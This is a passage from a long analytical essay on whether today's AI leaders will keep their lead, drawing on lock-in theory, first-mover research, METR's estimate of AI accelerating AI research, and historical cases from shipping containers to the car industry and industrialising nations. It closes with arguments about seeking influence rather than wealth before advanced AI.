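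Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the milder cases are everywhere but think avoidable mistakes are rare, because somebody can usually make money by correcting them. Arthur considered technologies without owners and deliberately left out patents and trade secrets. In real markets, the owner of a better product can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years, but longer-recording VHS machines outsold Sony's within months of their launch. Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

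The sceptics make the stronger case about bad products, but whether a company leads on merit matters less to someone choosing an employer or an investment. A company that stayed ahead because it was the best would make its early shareholders just as rich as one that stayed ahead by luck. The sceptics' argument about ownership is more worrying for today's AI leaders, because a wealthy challenger with a better model could buy its way into the market. QWERTY is also a poor example of a company keeping its lead, because any manufacturer could build a machine that used the layout, even though it has lasted for well over a century.

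### Where an AI company could get a lasting advantage

Economists who study AI disagree more about how strong the leaders' possible advantages are than about what they are. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey, describes AI as both lowering barriers to entry and strengthening dominant firms.

Training a model costs the same however many customers use it, which is the simplest reason to expect a few winners. Suppose each company spends $10 billion on training, which it has to recover within a year, and $100 a year serving each customer. A leader with 100 million customers breaks even by charging each of them $200 a year, while a rival with 10 million has to charge $1,100. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than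 several. They expect fierce competition among less capable models.

That advantage weakens if models go out of date quickly, because the leader has to keep paying for new ones. A follower can often wait and train a similar model for less, using cheaper chips and methods that others have already worked out. And if last year's model is good enough for most office work, only the small part of the market that needs the best model will tend towards monopoly.

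Training also takes chips and electricity, which money can't always buy at short notice. A company that signed contracts early may have its data centres running while a latecomer waits for a grid connection. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power, which brings further growth. But its figures count against the view that the biggest company must pull away. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, while Anthropic was still the smaller of the two. Anthropic was winning more than its share of new business, as in the top row of the urn table. Two companies over a couple of years can't settle the matter, but they show that the flywheel isn't strong enough to protect every leader.

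More chip factories and power stations would reduce the value of having signed early, and so would models that need less computing power. Suppliers might also keep much of the profit. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes specialised chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models as much closer to an oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers) than to perfect competition. If the chip designer has fewer rivals than its customers do, it can raise prices until it captures most of the gain from their advantage. But high concentration doesn't prove that a company can do this. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bottlenecks, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a company may have a large market share simply because it is efficient.

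A company with a popular model has a record its rivals lack of what people ask for and where the model fails. Its engineers can use that record to fix mistakes, which attracts more users. This resembles the "learning by using" in Arthur's model and has the same limit. If engineers learn much less from the millionth conversation than from the thousandth, a smaller company soon has enough conversations. Companies can also produce their own training data in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. And a rival can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation, unless the leader finds a way to stop it.

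Typists stayed with QWERTY because switching meant relearning how to type. Similarly, a business that has connected an AI system to its files, tested it on its own work and trained its staff to supervise it won't change supplier for a slightly better model. But people give instructions to all the leading models in ordinary language, so they have less to relearn than a typist had. Developers can write software that sends each task to whichever model suits it, and AI could do much of the work of moving a business to another supplier. Switching would stay difficult if an assistant built up years of private knowledge about a customer and the company that owns the assistant made that knowledge hard to export.

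Google can put its models into a search engine and a phone system that people already use, and Microsoft can add AI to office software that companies already pay for. This advantage helps established technology companies more than specialist AI labs, so an investor who correctly predicts that leaders will stay ahead could still choose the wrong ones. The advantage is weaker when the difference in quality is obvious, since people will seek out a much better product. OpenAI attracted a huge audience without owning a search engine or a phone system. Competition authorities can also force companies to offer customers a choice.

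Talented researchers want talented colleagues and plenty of computing power, so leading labs can hire them more easily. But employees who leave take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and turned it into one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. The hiring advantage would also matter less if AI took over research, as Laine expects.

None of these advantages looks permanent by itself, but they could still be powerful together, since revenue pays for chips, chips attract researchers, and better models bring in revenue. Any rival with enough money can assemble the same combination, so a small group of lasting leaders seems more likely than a single one.

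### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models increasingly help to design better AI models, so a lab that has the best model could use it to develop the next one sooner. Remington could not use its typewriters this way. If this feedback is strong, the history of earlier industries may be a poor guide to whether today's AI leaders will stay ahead.

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had roughly doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5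 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The conclusion is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could speed up other developers.

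Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, so doubling its overall pace requires speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates that the work must be four to nine times faster at first, and perhaps ten times faster now, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

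Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have every reason to give them more computers for their experiments too, and those computers would account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

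Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI once he counts the extra computing power.

The difference affects who stays ahead, because a rich competitor can buy more computers for experiments but cannot buy an internal model that Anthropic decides not to sell.

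Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that month. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes, and the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Then Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in November 2026 in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

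The later remark is weaker evidence than the October report because only the report gave measurements. But the situation may have changed in the weeks between them, and AI could have contributed to gains without the index showing a faster trend. Anthropic may have had the feedback largely to itself for a time if Google was late to benefit. If Google is now benefiting too, feedback is speeding up both companies and will widen the gap only if the leader gets more of it.

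### When feedback outruns imitation

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, measured in months of progress at the pace before research accelerated. Suppose also that each month's worth of progress a lab has made adds 5 percent of that old pace to the speed of its research. Both labs benefit, but the leader's boost is larger by six times 5 percent, or 30 percent of the old pace. This feedback widens the gap by 0.3 months every month.

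The rival can also learn from the leader's papers, products and former employees. If this closes 10 percent of the gap each month, the rival gains 0.6 months at first, and the lead shrinks. In general:

next month's gap = this month's gap × (1 + feedback rate − copying rate)

| Feedback rate | Copying rate | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3.2 months | 1.8 months |
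| 5% | 5% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5% | 2% | 8.6 months | 12.2 months |
| 0% | 2% | 4.7 months | 3.7 months |

The lead grows only when feedback is stronger than copying. At a feedback rate of 5 percent, the rival catches up if copying alone would halve the gap in less than about 13.5 months.

METR's estimate gives a very rough idea of the feedback rate. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as would have taken 24 months at its old pace, and its pace roughly doubled. Dividing that 100 percent increase by 24 gives about 4 percent for each month's worth of progress, or a little over 3 percent if AI caused four fifths of the increase. Tadepalli's account would put the figure at around 2 percent or lower. Rivals would not have to copy very fast to cancel feedback at any of these rates, though the rate could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as good ideas become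 harder to find.

How fast rivals can copy a leading lab depends heavily on what they can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models. A lab that doesn't release its best model gives competitors less to study and nothing to distil, but it loses revenue that would have paid for computing power. The redactions in METR's assessment suggest that Anthropic thinks its competitors could use what it knows. But a competitor that learned all of it might still have too few chips to run the experiments.

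The leading lab's advantage in capability can also grow while customers wait less time for a rival to match its current models. If both labs progress at three times the old pace, a rival that is behind by nine months of progress at the old pace reaches the leader's current level in three. The shorter wait helps little in the areas that worry Leicht, cyberattacks and financial trading, where the size of the gap matters more than how long it takes to cross.

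If AI progress accelerates fast enough, the leader could also reach superintelligence first even while its lead shrinks. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, reaches superintelligence within a year. In the top row of the table, where copying clearly wins, the rival is still about three months' worth of progress behind after a year.

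## The case that early leads fade, and the record of earlier technologies

In "AI Will Not Make You Rich", a 2025 essay for the magazine Colossus, retired venture investor Jerry Neumann argues that many people now rushing to own part of AI will lose money even if the technology transforms the economy. He expects intense competition among the companies building AI to pass most of the gains to the businesses and households that use it. A few early founders and investors may make fortunes, but he thinks newcomers should avoid the model companies.

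### The microprocessor and the shipping container

Engineers at Intel invented the microprocessor in 1971 so that they wouldn't have to design new chips for every desk calculator. Hobbyists then found they could build their own computers around it. The big computer makers took no interest, because their customers weren't asking for small machines. In 1976, the year Apple started, the *New York Times* mentioned personal computers only four times. This neglect gave small companies several years to grow. By the time IBM entered the market in 1981, Apple had raised $100 million by selling shares, and Neumann doubts that it would have survived competition from IBM two years earlier. The computing boom later enriched thousands of founders, employees and investors.

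The shipping container made very few people rich. Neumann takes most of its history from Marc Levinson's book *The Box*. In 1956 Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship. A container could move from truck to ship to train without anyone unpacking it, which saved labour and cut the time that ships sat idle in port. Everybody could see the advantage, but it was unclear whether McLean could get past the unions, railways and regulators that had reasons to stop him.

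Because the idea was so obvious, he had little time to build defences against competitors. American officials began to standardise container sizes in 1958, which made it hard for him to build the industry around his own design. Around 1965, when containers started to look workable, every large shipping line entered the business. They ordered more ships than the trade could fill, and a price war followed. Meanwhile, ships and ports kept getting bigger and more expensive.

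McLean sold SeaLand to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in January 1969. The shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig, who had invested $8.5 million at $8.50 a share in 1965, also sold in 1969, at $50 a share. Neumann can find hardly anyone else who got rich from container shipping itself. Reynolds and other companies that bought into the business in the late 1960s gained little from it. Shipbuilders did well until demand collapsed after about 1973. McLean went back into shipping in 1978, and his new company was bankrupt by 1986.

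The bigger winners were companies that had goods to ship. IKEA, whose flat-packed furniture suited containers, grew from a provincial Scandinavian firm in 1972 into the world's largest furniture retailer by 2008. Walmart used the more predictable deliveries to hold less stock. Sears also bought cheaper goods, but it didn't change the way it did business and lost ground to Walmart.

Neumann expects AI to follow the same course. The usefulness of a thinking machine was obvious, so the largest technology companies entered at once, and he thinks only a few of them will survive the cost of building models. Start-ups that build products on those models are also at risk, because the model companies can raise their prices or copy successful products. He would rather invest in firms that use AI to sell more at lower prices, in fields such as health care, education and professional services, but he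 expects consumers to gain the most.

These predictions partly conflict. If a few model companies are strong enough to take the profits of every business that depends on them, they may also be able to keep some of the gains Neumann expects customers to get. Shipping lines formed cartels after their price war, and Maersk and Evergreen became very large. So container shipping is good evidence that early investors in an expensive, crowded industry can do badly, but weaker evidence that nobody will profit from it later.

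### Whether AI comes late in the computing wave

Neumann chose the container because of a theory by the economist Carlota Perez, who counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. The first brought factory machines and canals. Steam and railways, steel and heavy engineering, oil and mass production, and finally computing followed. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains, each revolution begins with an installation period of 20 to 30 years, in which investors fund a burst of new companies and almost always inflate a bubble. After the crash comes a deployment period of similar length, when institutions adapt to the technology. Perez divides each period into two phases, and Neumann adds what each means for investors:

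| Phase | What happens | Computing, in Neumann's account | What it means for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irruption | Outsiders experiment while big companies look away | From 1971 into the 1980s | The winners pay well but are hard to spot |
| Frenzy | Money pours in until a bubble bursts | The 1990s, ending in the dot-com crash | Taking big risks pays until the crash |
| Synergy | Companies build useful products on cheap, overbuilt infrastructure | The years after the crash | Patience and careful selection pay |
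| Maturity | Established companies absorb whatever is new | Today | Outsiders find few openings |

Shipping containers arrived in the maturity phase of mass production. Neumann thinks AI has arrived in the maturity phase of computing and will therefore mostly strengthen companies that are already large.

Perez (2024) agrees that AI belongs to the computing revolution, since it depends on microprocessors and the internet, but she places it in the middle of that revolution. She compares it to plastics, which companies developed in the 1930s, halfway through the age of mass production and before its most prosperous decades. The web page for her next book, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, gives 50 to 60 years as the usual length of a revolution. Counted from 1971, the computing revolution should therefore end between 2021 and 2031, which would fit Neumann's view. But Perez thinks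 this revolution has lasted much longer than the others, and she treats its present stage as an open question.

The theory rests on only five cases. Its author and one of its closest followers disagree about whether computing is half finished or nearly over, so investors can't rely on it for timing.

Neumann's own tests for a new wave are more useful. He would expect a long period of uncertainty in which many people experimented cheaply and without asking permission. He says AI fails this test because most people use models that big companies own, though he might change his mind if anybody could build and train a language model on a laptop. Open-weight models partly meet the test because anyone can download and freely modify them, but training a frontier model from scratch still costs far more than a hobbyist could pay.

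He also exaggerates how ready the big companies were. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI, then a fairly small lab, turned the idea into a mass product five years later. Neumann expected the largest technology companies to own the surviving AI developers. Amazon and Google are among the big investors in Anthropic, but Anthropic stayed independent while it was private and listed its own shares in November 2026.

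Neumann told people who had not already invested in a model company not to bother, and he repeated his thesis later in 2025 on the Odd Lots podcast episode *Jerry Neumann on the Problem With Investing in AI Right Now*. That advice has been expensive so far, since investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion by May 2026. The share price rose somewhat less than the valuation because the company also issued new shares. The rise doesn't refute the comparison with containers, since Ludwig made nearly six times his money before the industry's worst years. But Ludwig had sold by then, and a shareholder who waits for the competition Neumann predicts may not sell in time.

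### How often the first company wins

The container is a single case, and marketing researchers have studied many more. Surveys from the 1970s and 1980s suggested that companies that opened a new market typically kept about 30 percent of it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these surveys had left out the failures, because the main database covered only surviving businesses. It also relied on managers to describe their own companies' history, and about 52 percent of the businesses in it called themselves pioneers.

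Golder and Tellis relied on accounts written while each market was developing, which corrects for the way success changes memories. They examined 50 product categories, using 450 articles and 125 books, and identified the first company to sell in each of 36 of them. In the 1960s, the financial press described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. A reader today would probably think that description referred to McDonald's.

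They also recorded each market's early leader, the company that had the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under their original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Still led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. They often won by spending heavily on a product that someone else had already tried. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Gillette, which overtook the Star safety razor with a long series of innovations.

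An early leader has by definition already beaten its early competitors, and Golder and Tellis did not count all the other late entrants that failed. Their results therefore don't show that companies should wait 13 years. Golder and Tellis also measured market share and survival, which matter less to founders than the money they make. A founder who sold the company for a fortune would count as a failure if the buyer later dropped the brand.

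OpenAI and Anthropic already lead a large, fast-growing market, so they resemble the early leaders more than the pioneers, which makes their prospects look much better. Golder and Tellis also cite a comparison in which 19 of 25 leading American brands from 1923 were still first in their markets 60 years later. But those brands sold products such as soup, chewing gum and flour, which hardly changed. Among the pioneers, 67 percent of those selling durable goods failed, compared with 28 percent of those selling other goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

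Later research supports that explanation. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by the management scholars Lieberman and Montgomery, reviewed two decades of studies. Moving first can help a company that can keep its technology to itself, take scarce resources before others do, make it hard for customers to switch, or offer something that becomes more valuable as more people use it. It helps less when technology changes fast and customers broadly agree on which product is better, because a newcomer can then overtake the leader with a better one. AI technology is changing very fast, and most customers want the most capable model they can afford.

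A company can survive this, as Samsung did in memory chips. It kept its lead through several generations by entering each one first, charging high prices before rivals arrived, and spending the profits on the next generation. A leading AI lab could try the same, but it would have to retake the lead every few months, and competitors respond faster than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major new products, which found that the average time before a first competitor appeared fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

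Leads can also take years to fade. One study in the same review found that pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. Someone who expects full automation in three years could accept that finding and still want a job at the market leader, because even a lead that fades within a decade might last until then.

Researchers have never agreed on how to measure first-mover advantage. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes decades of argument over what counts as a market and which company was first in it. Lieberman and Montgomery, for instance, object that Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a latecomer to copying when it pioneered plain-paper copying. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that some do in the right circumstances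 and with some luck.

### When the car industry closed to newcomers

The history of the early American car industry better supports the fear of a closing window. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traced every company that sold cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966, about 725 in all. In 1907 alone, 82 companies entered. The number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909, then fell almost continuously to 9 in 1941, even though people were buying far more cars. After 1922, few companies tried to enter.

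The economist Steven Klepper explained this through the cost of research. A method that saves ten dollars a car is worth far more to a company that makes a million cars than to one that makes a thousand, so big companies spend more on finding such methods and their costs fall further. Growth takes time, which gives early entrants an advantage that latecomers can't easily make up. Among companies that had survived 15 years, those that entered by 1904 were 76 percent less likely to close in a given year than those that entered after 1909.

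The three companies that eventually dominated the industry all had roots in those early years. Ford started in 1903, General Motors combined firms that dated from 1901 to 1903, and Chrysler grew out of a company founded in 1904. None was among the 69 firms that entered before 1901. The period for founding a lasting leader was therefore short, perhaps a decade, and the leaders then kept their positions for a very long time.

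That was little help to people choosing an employer or an investment at the time. Someone who picked one of the 272 producers at random in 1909 had at best about a one in thirty chance of picking one that would still be making cars in 1941. According to *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006), shakeouts tend to come sooner in industries where technology advances quickly. People picking AI companies may therefore have less time to see who is winning.

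Most of the successful challengers came from inside the industry. Employees of existing car makers founded 145 of the entrants, and these companies survived longer than those whose founders lacked experience. Four early Detroit firms (Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, which became part of General Motors) had 41 descendants, founded by their former employees or by former employees of those spinoffs. Ten of the twelve later entrants around Detroit that became leading producers were among these descendants. For a worker, the best early job may have been one that taught enough to start a competing company.

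### How much of the gain innovators keep

Even a company that stays ahead may keep only a little of the value it creates. The economist William Nordhaus studied the American economy from 1948 to 2001 and concluded, in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the benefit of innovation and consumers received most of the rest. A 2004 version of the paper put the innovators' share at about 2.2 percent. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year as others copied them.

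A simplified calculation shows how a 7 percent share becomes 2 percent. If an innovation benefits society by the same amount every year for ever, then:

innovators' share of the total = first-year share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly rate of decline)

The discount rate converts future benefits into today's money. At an assumed rate of 9 percent, the typical past innovator captured 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.2 percent, of the total gain. An AI company that kept half the gain at first and lost only 5 percent of its share each year would capture about 32 percent. A lasting lead would therefore be very valuable, but past innovators typically kept a much smaller share and lost it faster.

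Neumann cites forecasts, made by economists in 2023 and 2024, that AI will add between $1 trillion and $7 trillion a year to the world economy within a decade. If the whole gain arrived today and lasted for ever, the innovators' share at Nordhaus's average rate would be worth between about $240 billion and $1.7 trillion. The private investors who valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion evidently expected AI to add far more than those forecasts predicted, or expected AI companies to keep a much larger share than past innovators did. They may also have overpaid. Nordhaus blamed the technology bubble of the 1990s on the "alchemist fallacy", the mistake of expecting gold to keep its price once people can make it cheaply.

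His 2 percent is an average across the whole economy, though, and it hides large differences. A few companies could have kept far more, and even a small share of an enormous gain can make founders extremely rich.

### Leads that ended and leads that lasted

MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975. Apple and dozens of others soon followed, and IBM took the lead after entering the market in 1981. But IBM had built its machine from other companies' parts and used an operating system from Microsoft, so competitors such as Compaq could make computers that ran the same programs. IBM left the business in 2005. Microsoft, which had bought the operating system from another company, earned money on nearly every computer that copied IBM's.

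AltaVista opened in 1995 and became one of the most popular search engines. Google, founded three years later, gave better results by counting the links between pages, and people could switch to it by typing a different address. Yahoo, then one of the web's most popular sites, hired Google in 2000 to answer its users' searches, which helped make a competitor famous.

Nokia sold more mobile phones than any other company for over a decade and had enormous factories and a trusted brand. Then Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and phones using Google's Android software followed a year later. Buyers wanted a pocket computer with plenty of apps, which Nokia was bad at making, and in 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that found a similar pattern among European phone networks. Operators that had pioneered second-generation networks lost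 their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

The Bell telephone company, by contrast, lasted for more than a century. It began selling telephones in 1877, and Golder and Tellis report that it secured its position by paying Western Union 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years to settle a patent dispute. When Bell's patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered, and within about 15 years they ran roughly half of America's telephones. Bell recovered by buying competitors and controlling the long-distance lines the independents needed. Regulators later accepted it as a monopoly, and it remained one until the government broke it up in 1984.

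Microsoft has dominated desktop computing since the 1980s because customers who left Windows had to give up programs written for it. Google has led web search for more than 20 years. It started with better results, then used its advertising revenue to pay phone and browser makers to set it as their default search engine. Those payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.

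AltaVista and Nokia had popular products, but Bell, Microsoft and Google also controlled something a rival could not get just by making a better product. Bell had the long-distance lines, Microsoft had the programs that ran only on Windows, and Google had the default position on most phones. Having many users was not enough to protect Friendster, once the largest social network in the United States. The Saylor Academy textbook chapter *Barriers to Entry, Technology, and Timing* uses Friendster's fall to argue that a head start lasts only if a company uses it to build assets that rivals can't match.

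Even these assets mostly protected a company within one kind of product. Microsoft failed in phones despite its wealth and its purchase of Nokia's phone business. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer but collapsed when personal computers replaced minicomputers. If AI keeps changing as quickly as it has, the leaders will have to survive many such changes in a short time.

Google is probably the most encouraging example for an AI lab. In its early years, users could have left at any time, but it stayed better than its rivals long enough to establish a more secure position. OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same by becoming the standard assistant on phones and in offices, but Apple, Google and Microsoft already control many of the platforms used there.

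### The countries that industrialised first

Countries are a stronger precedent for lock-in than companies. Britain, its neighbours and the United States industrialised before most of the world, and as a group they stayed far richer for more than a century. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated in 1997 that the gap in income per person between the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1990.

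The leaders did change places within the group. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century, and Perez argues that each technological revolution has altered the ranking of the great powers. But Britain stayed rich after losing first place. An early start kept countries near the top much more reliably than it kept any one of them in first place.

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri examined how 25 technologies spread across the world over two centuries. They found that long delays before inventions reached poor countries explain a good part of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, poor countries started using new technologies much sooner, but used them much less intensively than rich ones did. A country may have had tractors, for example, but far fewer per farmer.

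This suggests that AI's benefits may not spread evenly even if people everywhere can open the same chatbot. A company in Lagos might get access to a model on the day it is released but lack the money, electricity or digital records to use it as heavily as a company in London does. But the earlier divergence also had causes with no clear parallel in AI, including colonial rule, and historians disagree about how much each contributed.

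Some countries did catch up. Japan industrialised in the late nineteenth century, South Korea went from poverty to wealth in about two generations after the Korean War, and China has since grown even faster on a far larger scale. But Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in 2021 that poor countries, on average, began to grow faster than rich ones only around 2000. Trammell dates the worldwide catch-up from about 1950. The date depends partly on whether large countries such as China are given more weight.

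The gap also closed slowly, by about 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the rich world's income would need about a century to reach a quarter of it.

National leads lasted longer than company leads partly because people can change employers more easily than countries. An engineer who left Olds could use what he had learned there to start a competitor across town. Most farmers in nineteenth-century India could not move to Manchester, and knowing how a cotton mill worked would not have given them the money to build one. For individuals, the precedent is most worrying if a good life in an AI economy comes to depend on things that are hard to obtain, such as citizenship of a country that taxes AI companies.

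### If nobody can leave to start a rival

Laine and Trammell could accept nearly all of this history and still deny that it applies, because it was people who overturned the old leaders. Hobbyists built computers that IBM didn't want to make, car workers left to found better car companies, and poor countries caught up by putting underused workers into factories. Under full automation, a leading company's best researcher would be a machine that couldn't resign, and a human founder would have no skill that an established company's own computers couldn't supply more cheaply.

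This objection is serious, but it applies only after full automation. Until then, people can leave AI labs and take ideas with them, as Anthropic's founders did. The history is therefore still a reason to doubt that today's leader will lead when human labour loses its value. It becomes a weaker reason as AI takes over research, because departing employees will know less of what a rival needs.

Companies could also lose their leads after full automation, since many earlier leaders fell to other rich organisations rather than to poor outsiders with new ideas. The shipping lines that wiped out the profits in container transport were established companies with plenty of capital, as was Apple when it challenged Nokia, and governments broke up Bell. Owners could keep undercutting one another as long as several of them had enough computing power and wanted a larger share of the same market.

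The objection is much stronger on the question of who could replace the losers. If one company's machines beat another's, wealth would pass from one group of shareholders to another, and people without capital would not move up. McLean, who started with a single truck, could not have entered such a contest.

Neumann's forecast about customers would also change. Competition could still push prices down, but a household without wages or savings can't buy much even at low prices. Such a household would depend on what governments or other people chose to give it.

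## The case for using these years to gain influence rather than wealth

In January 2026, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that well-off people who fear the permanent underclass should use these years to influence how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. He thinks they are worrying about the wrong thing, because even people without wages or savings would probably live very well on what others gave them.

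### Why Alexander thinks being less rich matters little

Getting rich now matters a great deal only if people survive, AI produces enormous wealth and a few owners keep practically all of it. Alexander calls such futures "a tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty. If AI never makes human labour obsolete, people can go on earning and there is no deadline. If AI destroys humanity, money won't help anyone. If AI makes the economy vastly richer and the gains spread even slightly, almost everyone will live well.

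He joked that the worst case in this future was owning a moon in a galaxy that belonged to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Many readers disliked the joke, so he restated the argument with figures in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, as it might in a new industrial revolution, someone with $25,000 in shares that kept pace with it would have $2.5 million. People with nothing would need others to give up 1 percent of the total, which would equal the whole economy today. If industry spread across the solar system and the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

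The argument is less reassuring for people outside rich countries, because governments spend most of that money at home. Laine's figures in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* imply that 1 percent of American billionaires' wealth would give each person on Earth only a little over $700, even after hundredfold growth. In the slower of Alexander's two cases, the world's poor would need far more than a little charity from American billionaires.

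Alexander also admits that people in the first industries AI disrupts, possibly a great many of them, may have a very bad time and run out of savings before the economy has grown enough to help them. He therefore recommends having enough money to get through the transition. He also sees some use in becoming a literal oligarch, but thinks that going from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one would bring little except pride. He adds that nobody needs a job at an AI company just to own AI shares.

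### The last chance to leave a mark

Alexander's case for seeking influence starts from the same premise. He argues that anyone able to change the world could become rich, because somebody would pay them either to do it or not to do it. He infers that if nobody can become rich after the next few years, nobody will be able to change the world either.

This argument overlooks the kinds of influence that people can't sell. A citizen who votes or joins a successful campaign may help change a country without being able to charge for it, and Laine expects politics to stay open to newcomers longer than business does. People in a country that remained a democracy might keep some influence long after they had lost any chance of making a fortune.

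Alexander also appeals to vanity. If humanity spreads across millions of galaxies, he argues, countless historians will study the few people who were alive at the start, and even a small good deed may be remembered forever. His example is St Veronica, who in Christian tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. Readers pointed out that the Gospels don't mention her, and Alexander replied that he was using her as a metaphor.

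People who don't care about fame have a more serious reason to seek influence. Alexander worries about coups by AI executives, rule by a tiny group of technology owners, and humanity gradually losing control of its affairs. He thinks people who fear these outcomes should work to prevent them, since starting an ordinary software company would not put them among the rulers.

### Whether the rich would share

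Alexander expects the rich to share partly because many people making fortunes from AI say they want to give money away. Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth. Industry leaders have also proposed public schemes, and Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes some of them. In April OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and on returns from AI, and a four-day working week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used to favour a basic income and now prefers giving people access to AI's productive power. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income".

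None of these proposals is binding. Axios also reports that the billionaires know the politics of extreme wealth could quickly turn dangerous. That gives them a good reason to share while voters can still raise taxes and workers can still strike, but Laine fears what will happen once people have lost that leverage.

In the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one reader who sided with Laine objected that generosity towards distant strangers depends on culture, which nobody predicts well and which superintelligence would probably change. Powerful people also have urges besides charity, including the urge to dominate. Even if total giving were large, some people could end up depending on a cruel patron.

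These objections are a good reason to have savings, but they also support political work. Saving more won't make billionaires more generous, but a campaign might win people a legal right to a share of the gains from AI while they still have bargaining power. And if property rights would not survive superintelligence, as *On Owning Galaxies* argues, having influence before it arrives would be far more useful than having savings.

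### Aims that can always use more money

Alexander imagines people in the far future who envy a neighbour's moon because it is 20 percent bigger. The difference would hardly affect their comfort, but *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay from July 2026, argues that it could greatly affect how long they live. Extra rooms in a mansion soon add very little, but a mind that runs on a computer needs energy for every year of its life. A person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The owner of one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time, so the gap would trouble only people who kept wanting more years.

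A reader of Laine's essay gave a more immediate reason to want wealth. After AGI, people might be able to buy higher intelligence, better health or more energy. If these improvements stayed expensive, the rich could gain advantages over everyone else that a comfortable income would not make up for.

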